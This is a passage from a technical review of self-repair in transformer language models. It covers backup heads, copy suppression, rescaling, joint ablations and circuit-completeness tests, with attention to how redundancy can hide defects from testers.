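The regular compensation at layer 23 is also a poor example of a backup, because almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer and suppressed it less after the ablation. Attention layers that took over the work contributed more when the ablation was earlier in the network. This is a second reason the 92% doesn't measure how reliable a backup is.

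Attention layer 20 makes up for some of what layer 18 would have added to the answer. Layer 18 may also supply information that other layers use, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the network replaced that information too.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that the untidy relation between direct and total effects might come from removing a whole attention layer, which is a drastic ablation. They therefore removed one head at a time, replacing its output with the output it gave on unrelated text. Instead of factual prompts, which are a narrow kind of text, they used The Pile, a large mixed collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models.

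Most heads matter on only a few tokens, and averaging over all tokens would obscure their effect on those few. So for each head, the researchers also looked separately at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family, removing many of the heads in the later layers hurt the model less than their direct effect would suggest. Self-repair is therefore common and does not require a special task or the removal of a whole layer.

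The compensation is also incomplete, and much less regular than the layer-23 result might suggest. The researchers plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads, chosen as illustrations, in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed compensation on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, but the loss from removing it bore no clear relation to that effect, which the researchers take as a hint that the network compensates for this head almost fully. On some tokens the network overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher without the head than with it. They conclude that a simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, is plainly false.

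They also warn against measuring repair as a percentage of the removed head's contribution. If a head adds 0.01 to a token's logit and later parts add 0.2 after its removal, the repair comes to 2,000%, and a few such cases distort an average. No single figure therefore describes well how much of a head's contribution a network restores.

Because how much other parts compensate varies so much from token to token, a broken head will probably cause a visible loss on some tokens. A token-by-token comparison against a record of the healthy model might catch this, but an overall score might not. If losing the head causes a loss of half a logit on 2% of tokens and none elsewhere, the average loss is 0.01 logits.

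When some heads were removed, nothing else in the model seemed to compensate. Rushing and Nanda report this anecdotally for previous-token heads, which pass on information about the token just before the current one, and induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text (after "A B … A", they raise the score of "B"). They guess that the same heads always do these basic jobs because nearly every text requires them.

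### What a small effect can mean

When removing a part changes little, the part may be unimportant or the network may be compensating for its loss. Comparing direct with total effects helps to distinguish these cases, but only for parts that write directly to the answer. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, but later heads use its signal. Without compensation, removing it would lower the answer's logit by 2, but the logit falls by only 0.5 because another head supplies most of the same signal. The self-repair formula gives $-0.5 - 0 = -0.5$, which looks like damage spreading downstream, even though the network has made up for three quarters of the loss.

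All three studies measured compensation through direct effects, and Rushing and Nanda count this among the main limits of their work. The finding that self-repair happens mostly in late layers therefore partly reflects where this method can detect it. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. This shows that the model depends on those layers, but not whether other parts compensate for some of their loss. The same uncertainty applies to the previous-token heads, because they act through other heads.

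Single ablations can still be useful despite compensation. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually below 100%, so an automated search still has a signal to follow. Rushing and Nanda add that someone looking for a circuit only needs to know whether a head belongs in it, and that importance varies greatly between heads. If one head contributes 1 logit and another 0.01, the first still appears thirty times as important after 70% repair. Single ablations are less reliable for borderline heads. A head that contributes 0.2 logits, with 80% repair, shows a loss of 0.04 and ranks below a head that contributes 0.05 with no repair.

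Intervening on a single part does sometimes reveal that it is very important. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues found one MLP neuron that accounts for about half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. When they set the neuron to the value it has on the opposite statement, the model's combined margin on a true and a false statement fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so any compensation in the model did not hide the neuron's importance.

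The defence works well for researchers who want to explain behaviour, because their explanations can leave out some parts. It helps less with finding hidden defects, because it doesn't hold when other parts compensate completely or when compensation differs a lot between parts, and those cases matter most here. McGrath and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to compensate for the loss of important components. If so, the parts whose removal changes the output least may include some of the ones a tester most wants to find.

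### States that no text produces

A more basic objection, raised by Rushing and Nanda, is that ablation may create a combination of internal values that no input could produce. Training never prepared the model for that state, so its response may tell us little about normal operation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but changed their minds partly because some of the repair was a by-product of the final rescaling. In one case, setting a last-layer head to zero raised the correct token's score even on tokens where the head had been helping.

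Using values from real text reduces this problem without removing it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short geometric argument. Suppose the joint values of two neurons always lie inside a circle of radius $r$. On one text they are at $(r, 0)$, measured from the centre, and on another at $(0, r)$. An experimenter who takes the first neuron's value from the first text and the second neuron's value from the second text gets $(r, r)$, at a distance of

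$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre. Each value is natural, but the pair lies well outside the circle. The general proof covers nearly every shape the natural values could form, the exception being a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. Given enough such swaps, some will leave the natural region. The same study measured three popular kinds of intervention on trained networks and found that all of them shifted the internal values away from their usual distribution.

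Such a shift can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the values $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the result of that step is unchanged. Grant and colleagues contrast this with "pernicious" shifts, which activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The output may then match the experimenter's prediction for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. They built artificial examples of this, which show that it can happen but not how often. They also stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter claims to have shown.

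Three findings make it unlikely that compensation is only an artefact of unnatural states. One is that backup heads move names on ordinary text.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, without ablating anything. The comparison covered about 100,000 tokens and used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer undid a little of what the previous one had written. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on. When the researchers then varied the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a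 layer from such a model would therefore also remove some of the opposition to it that is present when the model runs normally. But the pattern was missing from GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, so it can't explain their result.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports the finding closest to real damage. It studied retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. When the researchers set the ten most important retrieval heads to zero, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from a net rise in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers, 0.32 from weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, and the remainder from the final rescaling. The network also compensated when the researchers kept the heads but compressed their weights to 4-bit integers,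 a change people make to models they intend to use. These experiments damaged several heads in one model, so they can't settle how networks respond to faults in general.

The objection still holds for amounts. A figure such as 5% or 70% is specific to the model, texts and ablation method used to measure it.

### How far to trust the circuits

Finding the 26 heads by hand took a lot of work, and most researchers now use automated methods that score or remove many parts one by one. If networks contain many overlapping parts, these methods should give unstable answers, and two studies from 2026 suggest they do.

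In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two such methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. Both methods estimate the effect of putting a component into the state it has on a different input. The two methods' circuits for the same task and model had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did, by 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other.

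Circuits built from single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples of the same task that the neurons common to most examples made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. Oddly, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left the model's accuracy on that task unchanged. Other neurons may have covered for the loss, or the method may have picked the wrong neurons, and we can't determine which from this result alone.

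In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the ACDC algorithm repeatedly on five Pythia models, extracting 75 circuits for a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. ACDC tests the connections between components one at a time and discards each one whose ablation barely changes the output. In the largest model, two runs on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.39. The circuits still seemed to do the same computation, and they worked well on each other's prompts.

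Redundancy offers a simple explanation, much like the one Makou and colleagues give. Suppose connections A and B form an OR gate. If the algorithm tests A first, removing it doesn't change the output, so the algorithm discards A and then keeps B as the only remaining route. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Small differences between samples can change which connection it keeps. A part's absence from a circuit therefore doesn't show that the part does nothing.

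The parts that appeared repeatedly across runs fit this explanation. Previous-token heads and induction heads together do the core of the copying, and between 85% and 100% of that mechanism appeared under every condition. In the earlier experiments, these same kinds of head seemed to have no backup. A search that removes one part at a time should be most reliable for parts that nothing else can replace.

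The way researchers check a circuit can hide the problem again. A strict check keeps only the connections that the algorithm selected. A common, looser check keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, so information can also travel along routes that the algorithm discarded. Makou and colleagues found that the looser check raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

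## Experiments that remove several parts at once

Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers does little harm, because other heads make up for most of the damage. To see how much depends on those heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the eight documented backups along with the name movers. It used 96 versions of one sentence template and set each removed head's output to zero. In the intact model, the margin (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) was 2.57.

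| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the heads together cuts the margin by half, while the losses from removing them one at a time add up to only about a quarter of it. For random sets of the same size, the sum and the joint loss are about equal. The extra loss comes from removing both groups together. If we treat each group as a single part, their interaction is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers work, and by 1.02 once they are gone.

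With all eleven heads removed, the model still ranked the right name higher on 71% of prompts, so these heads can't be the only ones that supply the answer.

### Scoring every head twice

The researchers also tried to find the backups without using the labels. They scored each of the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much the effect of removing it grows once the name movers are gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S,u}) - E(z_0 - z_u), \qquad E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

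Here $z_0$ is the intact model's list of logits, $z_u$ is the list with head $u$ removed, $z_S$ is the list with the name movers removed, and $z_{S,u}$ is the list with both removed. In the second formula, $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. So $E$ is a weighted variance, which the researchers average over the prompts.

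Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%. If removing a head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and leaves John's alone, $E$ is 0.16. If it lowers both by 1, the probabilities stay the same and $E$ is zero. If, after the name movers are removed, removing the same head lowers Mary's logit by 2, $E$ rises to 0.64, and the head's score is 0.48.

The researchers checked the ranking against the labels using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new score reached 0.941, which means it correctly ordered about 1,000 of the 1,064 possible pairings of the 8 backups with the 133 other heads. The best of the standard methods that score heads one at a time in the intact network, a gradient method, reached 0.665, or about 708 pairs. Ranking heads by the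 damage from removing each one alone gave 0.603.

Most of the gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the name movers are removed. Measuring the effect only after removal gives 0.758, because heads that matter whether or not the name movers are present also rank high. Applying the same gradient method in both states and subtracting the results gives 0.938. Using averages or values from other prompts as replacements gives only slightly higher figures than using zeros.

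Despite an ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, and only six of the top twenty were. The list is still useful, because chance would put fewer than one documented backup in the top eight. Some of the other heads on the list may be real backups that nobody has documented.

The labels also favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model alone, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. They found five, three of them documented backups. The new score reached 0.983 on this set, while single ablation got 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

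Ranking heads in the intact model simply by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers did almost as well on the original labels, at 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof that intact-state scores can't find a dormant backup, because the proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. But all eight backups are in the last three layers, so a ranking that favours late heads scores higher for that reason. Among heads in those layers, the result fell to 0.776, compared with 0.909 for the conditional score.

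### The wrong three heads

The ranking of backup heads depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal disturbs the model. The researchers tried 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task, and in how far they shifted the output. When these trios were removed instead of the name movers, recovery of the documented backups on fresh prompts was about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers.

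The eight heads labelled "backup" differ more than these figures suggest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head matters before and after the loss of the name movers, using values from another prompt as replacements. Removing head 10.2 harmed the answer by 0.05 with the name movers present and by 0.31 without them. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Two others became more important by smaller amounts. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers changed by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by their direct effects after the name movers were removed, and a head can have a sizeable direct effect then without having become more important. A method could therefore match these labels perfectly without finding the heads whose loss matters most.

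### How much the backups carry

Measured by direct contributions to the margin, the replacement comes from both the eight backups and the other 133 heads. In the intact model, the three name movers together add 2.52, the backups add 0.57, and the other heads subtract 0.77. With the name movers removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39.

The backups' contribution has tripled, rising by 1.11. The other heads' contribution has risen by 1.16, mostly because their net effect no longer counts against the right name. The documented backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation, which helps explain why the model does fairly well even with all eleven heads removed.

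A rise in a head's contribution doesn't prove that the model needs it, so the researchers also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from responding to the loss. The margin fell to about 1.72, compared with 2.29 when the backups could respond. This difference of 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had grown, presumably because other parts responded in turn.

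Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional scores lowered the margin by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. Freezing the eight heads that fluctuate most closely with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, though only three of them are documented backups. A large drop in this test is therefore weak evidence that a head is a backup. Freezing a counterweight also lowers the margin, because the counterweight keeps opposing the answer after the part it opposed is removed. Freezing the top eight heads from another ranking, based on changes in direct contributions, lowered the margin by 1.62, and that top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right name.

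In a stricter comparison, the researchers removed the name movers along with each method's eight heads and checked whether the model behaved as it does without the name movers and the documented backups. With the heads chosen by the conditional score, the margin on a typical prompt differed by 0.99 between the two cases. The difference was 1.24 with eight random heads, so the improvement is modest by this measure, although the researchers describe the match as close. The match was better for the output as a whole, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.17 for the conditional score and 0.47 for random heads.

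### Weaker results on other circuits

No other circuit has documented backups, so the researchers needed a different standard. They removed a set of primaries, froze each remaining head in turn, and took the further loss as the amount of repair that head provides. They did this for four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, with three prompt forms each, and compared the resulting ranking of heads with the ranking by conditional score.

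A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.123 over the twelve cases. It was positive in eleven, so the orders do agree somewhat, but far too weakly to predict how much repair a given head provides. Even for the name movers, where the score had identified the documented backups well, the correlation was only 0.204. The score can apparently identify a small group of unusual heads without ranking the rest usefully.

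In eight other models with up to eight billion parameters, the researchers then removed the four strongest induction heads (which continue a repeated pattern) and the ten remaining heads with the highest conditional scores. In every model, this damaged the ability to continue a repeated sequence more than removing ten random heads did. But in three of the eight, choosing heads by the damage each caused when removed alone worked better than using the conditional score. Also, any head that matters for the task can do well on this test, whether or not it is a backup. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers had rejected raw damage as a criterion because the two lists of heads whose removal hurt accuracy most also matched the documented backups least.

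### Joint losses larger than the sum

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in MLP layers. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32, and measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). This interaction means that each layer matters more once the other is gone.

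An earlier study of this task described the early MLP layers as mostly a chain, with each layer relying on the ones before it. In a pure chain, every interaction would be negative. Among the first four layers, four of the six pairs had negative interactions. The two positive pairs both involve layer 2, which partly does the same work as layers 1 and 3. However, two layers can form a chain and also back each other up, in which case the interaction shows only the net effect.

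Much larger gaps have turned up in small networks. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten four-layer transformers to sort lists of integers and tested them on lists longer than any in training. Ye selected components whose gradients were large but whose removal did little. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8.

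Ye gets the figure of fourteen times what the individual results predict by comparing the joint drop with the average drop for one component, rather than with the sum of the individual drops. Across the ten networks, 35 attention heads met the criterion, or three to four per network. Counting only those heads, the individual drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop is about four times that. The results also vary widely between networks. In one, removing the components individually slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, the individual drops averaged 9 points and the joint drop was only 14 points.

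A drop in accuracy can also look like evidence of compensation when there is none. Suppose the right answer leads by 2, and three parts each contribute 0.9 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1.1, so the answer stays right. Removing all three leaves a deficit of 0.7, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls only in the joint test, even though the three contributions just add up and no part compensates for another. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in place, so some of the 43.8 points could come from this threshold. Measuring logits would help distinguish the threshold effect from compensation.

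*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many of the answers, and for 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. But removing single heads still reduced the lead of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Much of what looks like redundancy in the answers may therefore be several heads' contributions adding up to a larger lead than is needed to determine the answer.

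In both cases, a defect in one part leaves the answer unchanged, but the defect is easier to find when the parts' contributions add up. The failure of one part then shrinks the answer's lead, which a tester can see by recording the logits. If another part compensates, the lead may not shrink at all.

### Joint losses smaller than the sum

Joint removal can also do less damage than single removals would suggest. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a cell. The components here were features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network has picked out, many of them linked to a known biological process. Kendiukhov removed eight sets of three features, alone and in every combination, and measured the effect $d$ on features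 in a late layer. The ratio

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

is 1 if the effects add up. It averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same process, and the corresponding ratio for pairs was 0.74. Out of 5,000 measured effects, only 7 were larger than the sum.

Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, a reasonable name for features that carry overlapping information, but a backup produces the opposite, a ratio above 1. Each triplet contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the features may lie along one path. A chain of three links that each carry the whole signal would have a ratio of a third. The absolute values in the formula can also lower the ratio. If two features push a target by $+1$ and $-1$ and their effects add, their joint effect is zero, and so is their ratio. These results are fairly reassuring about hidden faults, since single removals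 overstated the joint damage, but they cover only eight triplets in one model.

Language models have also shown this pattern. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divided attention heads into communities and separately ablated the five strongest induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. In four models where the five heads matter on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole. However, the paper describes GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large as extreme cases of compensation. Rushing and Nanda had seen no sign of compensation for induction heads in anecdotal checks, so whether these heads have backups may depend on the model.

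Removing more components can do less total damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the name-moving circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, and removing them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the output towards the wrong name, so removing them raises it by 1.08. A safety test that removes a large set of components therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the damage that a smaller set of faults could do.

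### Damaging signals and restoring them

Trying many combinations takes a lot of compute, but restoring parts one at a time also reveals some backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effects of damaging and restoring each head in the name-moving circuit. To measure damage, they ran the model on a normal prompt and replaced one head's output with its output from a prompt with other names. To measure restoration, they ran the model on the other prompt and gave the head its output from the normal one.

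The two methods differed most for head 9.9, one of the three name movers. Damaging it lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th of 144 by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by damage. Restoration also missed the heads that detect a repeated name or pass that information on. They scored close to zero because restoring one does nothing while the others it works with are still in the wrong state.

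Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine damage and restoration to sort the connections in a circuit. Besides AND and OR gates, they distinguish adders, in which each input contributes a share. A search by damage finds all the inputs except some of those to OR gates, while a search by restoration finds all except some of those to AND gates. A connection found only by damage belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an adder.

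Searches that work by damaging the network differ in how much of an OR gate they find. Methods that discard connections one after another, such as ACDC, keep only one of the gate's inputs, and methods that estimate all the effects at once from gradients find none of them. In the experiments, OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked different functions that the task needs.

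The combined search adds little computation to the standard methods because it does not have to test groups of components. It needs a second prompt on which the model does not show the behaviour, and the two searches must be equally strict. If the damage search uses a higher threshold, it will miss weak adders that the restoration search finds, and the analyst will mistake them for backups. Chen and colleagues define a score to check for this. Compensation in real networks is a matter of degree, so a label such as OR depends on the chosen threshold.

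### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it gives the same output on its own as the full model does. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input to the AND gates and adders, but only one input to each OR gate. Anyone who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out the backups, which are the other inputs to the OR gates.

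Wang and colleagues introduced a stricter standard called completeness. It requires that removing any set $K$ of the circuit's components have the same result in the circuit as in the full model. Suppose A and B form an OR gate with a margin of 2, and the circuit contains only A. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if $K$ is A, removing it lowers the circuit's margin to 0 while the full model's stays at 2. This difference shows that the circuit is missing a component.

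A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so a full test is impractical, and a sample may miss the sets that matter. Chen and colleagues use a test that needs less computation, in which they remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. In the OR example, the behaviour would remain because B is still there. But this test has the reverse weakness, because a circuit that includes only one input of an AND gate can still pass. Removing that input is enough to destroy what the gate does.

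*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested completeness for a single choice of $K$, the three name movers. Without the backups, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest conditional scores reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. The documented circuit, which includes the known backups, had a gap of 0.30. The smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed. Only one of those eight is a documented backup, so passing a completeness test for one choice of $K$ doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads.

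Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) face the same problem in a model's weights in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the fewest that reproduce the model's output on a chosen kind of text. Everything else goes into a remainder. If two mechanisms do the same job, the preference for few pieces can push one of them into the remainder. Deleting the selected pieces to make the model forget a fact may then leave a working copy of the mechanism behind.

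One test for substitutes removes a piece from the full model and, separately, from a bare circuit without the rest of the model. If the rest of the model contains a substitute, removing the piece has little effect in the full model and more in the bare circuit. The test flagged pieces whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the bare circuit. Removing a piece from the bare circuit in effect ablates it together with all its possible substitutes in the rest of the model, so researchers don't need to know which substitute compensated.

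To check the test, the researchers trained a toy model to copy a number and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so each layer had to learn the task by itself. The decomposition missed many of the duplicated pieces, and the test flagged them. They then applied the test to two decompositions of small language models. One covered CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, and the test gave preliminary evidence that it lacked some redundant mechanisms. The other covered two common lines of Python and appeared complete. But in the Python case, removing a piece often did more damage in the full model than in the bare circuit, which makes the comparison unreliable. The test works only where the substitute covers the loss almost completely, so it suits the most dangerous kind of masking but would miss a backup that restores 70% of a lost logit.

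### Someone has to name the primaries

The conditional score found the backups because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. The analyst does not need the complete set, since the score still reached 0.94 starting from only one name mover. Adding the wrong heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered recovery to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Choosing heads with another role in the same circuit gave even lower scores, with 0.69 for the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and 0.36 for the circuit's induction heads.

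Even with the right primaries removed, removing candidates one at a time can miss backups that compensate for each other. Suppose $P$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ can each supply the full margin. With $P$ gone, removing either backup alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the margin, so both score zero. This problem seems to be limited in GPT-2 small. With the name movers gone, removing one documented backup lowers the margin by 0.102 on average, or 0.82 summed over all eight, while removing the eight together lowers it by 1.02. Testing candidates one at a time therefore misses about a fifth of their joint effect.

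An analyst who doesn't know which components are the primaries can look for ones that have a much larger effect when restored than their removal would suggest, as head 9.9 does. In Ye's sorting networks, a large gradient combined with a small effect on removal was a similar clue. Both tests require choosing a behaviour to measure, but someone looking for an unknown fault may not know which behaviour it affects. Restoration also needs a suitable second prompt. Backups have been documented for only one task in GPT-2 small, so there is no direct way yet to check how often a guess about the primaries would lead to the right backups in a larger model.

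## Experiments that trace how compensation works

For anyone looking for hidden faults, it matters how heads compensate for a loss, not just which heads do. Some mechanisms supply the missing answer from another source, while others only make the loss look smaller. The simplest mechanism involves no other head or neuron.

### Rescaling what remains

The final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, this divisor falls to $S'$. Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect for a head in the last layer whose output feeds only into the final sum:

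$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here logit is the correct token's original score relative to the average over all tokens, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The formula follows from comparing the token's score before and after the ablation. Before the ablation, the score is the token's share of the stream divided by $S$. Afterwards, it is the sum of that share and the change in the head's output, divided by $S'$.

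Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor makes up for nearly 40% of the head's contribution because it amplifies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than what any one head adds.

The stream tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions. The output of a head that strongly favours the right token usually points the same way as the rest of the sum, so removing it shortens the sum, and substituting the head's output from unrelated text seldom restores the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text,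 on 99% when they replaced it with the head's average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

Apart from a fixed bias in some models, rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen the gap between two tokens' logits but can't change which is higher. If losing a head has given the wrong token the higher logit, rescaling widens that token's lead.

To estimate how much rescaling contributes, the researchers measured the total repair for each head, subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to rescaling. Across many layers and models, rescaling restored about 30% of the removed head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough. The researchers capped the share at 0 and 100% for each token because the uncapped ratios were sometimes enormous, and they note that the result partly reflects how often rescaling exceeded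 the head's entire direct effect. Their summary also describes the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If the network restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and rescaling restored 30% of that effect, rescaling would account for half the repair.

### A head that pushes down what others predict

The name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small includes a head, 10.7, that lowers the score (logit) of the right name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what this head does on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the place where "love" already occurs, and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

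Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When the researchers removed everything the head does except these two things, 77% of its effect on the model's output remained.

Copy suppression leads to compensation without any further mechanism. In the name task, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream and head 10.7 suppresses it. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the removal, and divided its rise by the total change in all the later components. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, together accounted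 for 39%. The total is a net figure, so if some contributions fell, the shares of those that rose would add up to more than 100%.

Most of that 39% is reduced opposition to the right name. The backup heads in the same task instead raise the score of a name they attend to. They attend to it less when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

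The backup heads' compensation apparently doesn't depend on how strongly the model predicts "Mary". When the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit, most backup heads hardly reacted. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore suppress them, and the study did not identify it.

Head 10.7 has its own backup, head 11.10. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, the model no longer predicts that word strongly, so head 11.10 has little left to suppress. If head 10.7 is removed, head 11.10 suppresses more. A head can therefore oppose one component and have another as its backup, so "counterweight" and "backup" describe relationships between components rather than fixed types of head.

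### Neurons that erase

McGrath and colleagues had already found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and lower it less when an attention layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda explain the arithmetic with an example in which a component P adds $x$ to a logit and a later component N reads P's output and adds $-0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. Removing P also removes N's contribution, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although P's direct effect was $x$. The self-repair formula counts the difference of $0.7x$ as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over P's function.

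In the same example, if N cancels a fraction $c$ of what P writes, losing P reduces the net contribution to the answer by $(1-c)x$. Erasure therefore hides the loss completely only if $c = 1$, when P was adding nothing to the answer on balance. A backup, by contrast, can hide the loss of a part that supplied the entire answer.

Erasure occurs only if N responds to P. If an earlier component raises P and lowers N, and P's output doesn't affect N, then removing P leaves N unchanged and the logit drops by the full $x$.

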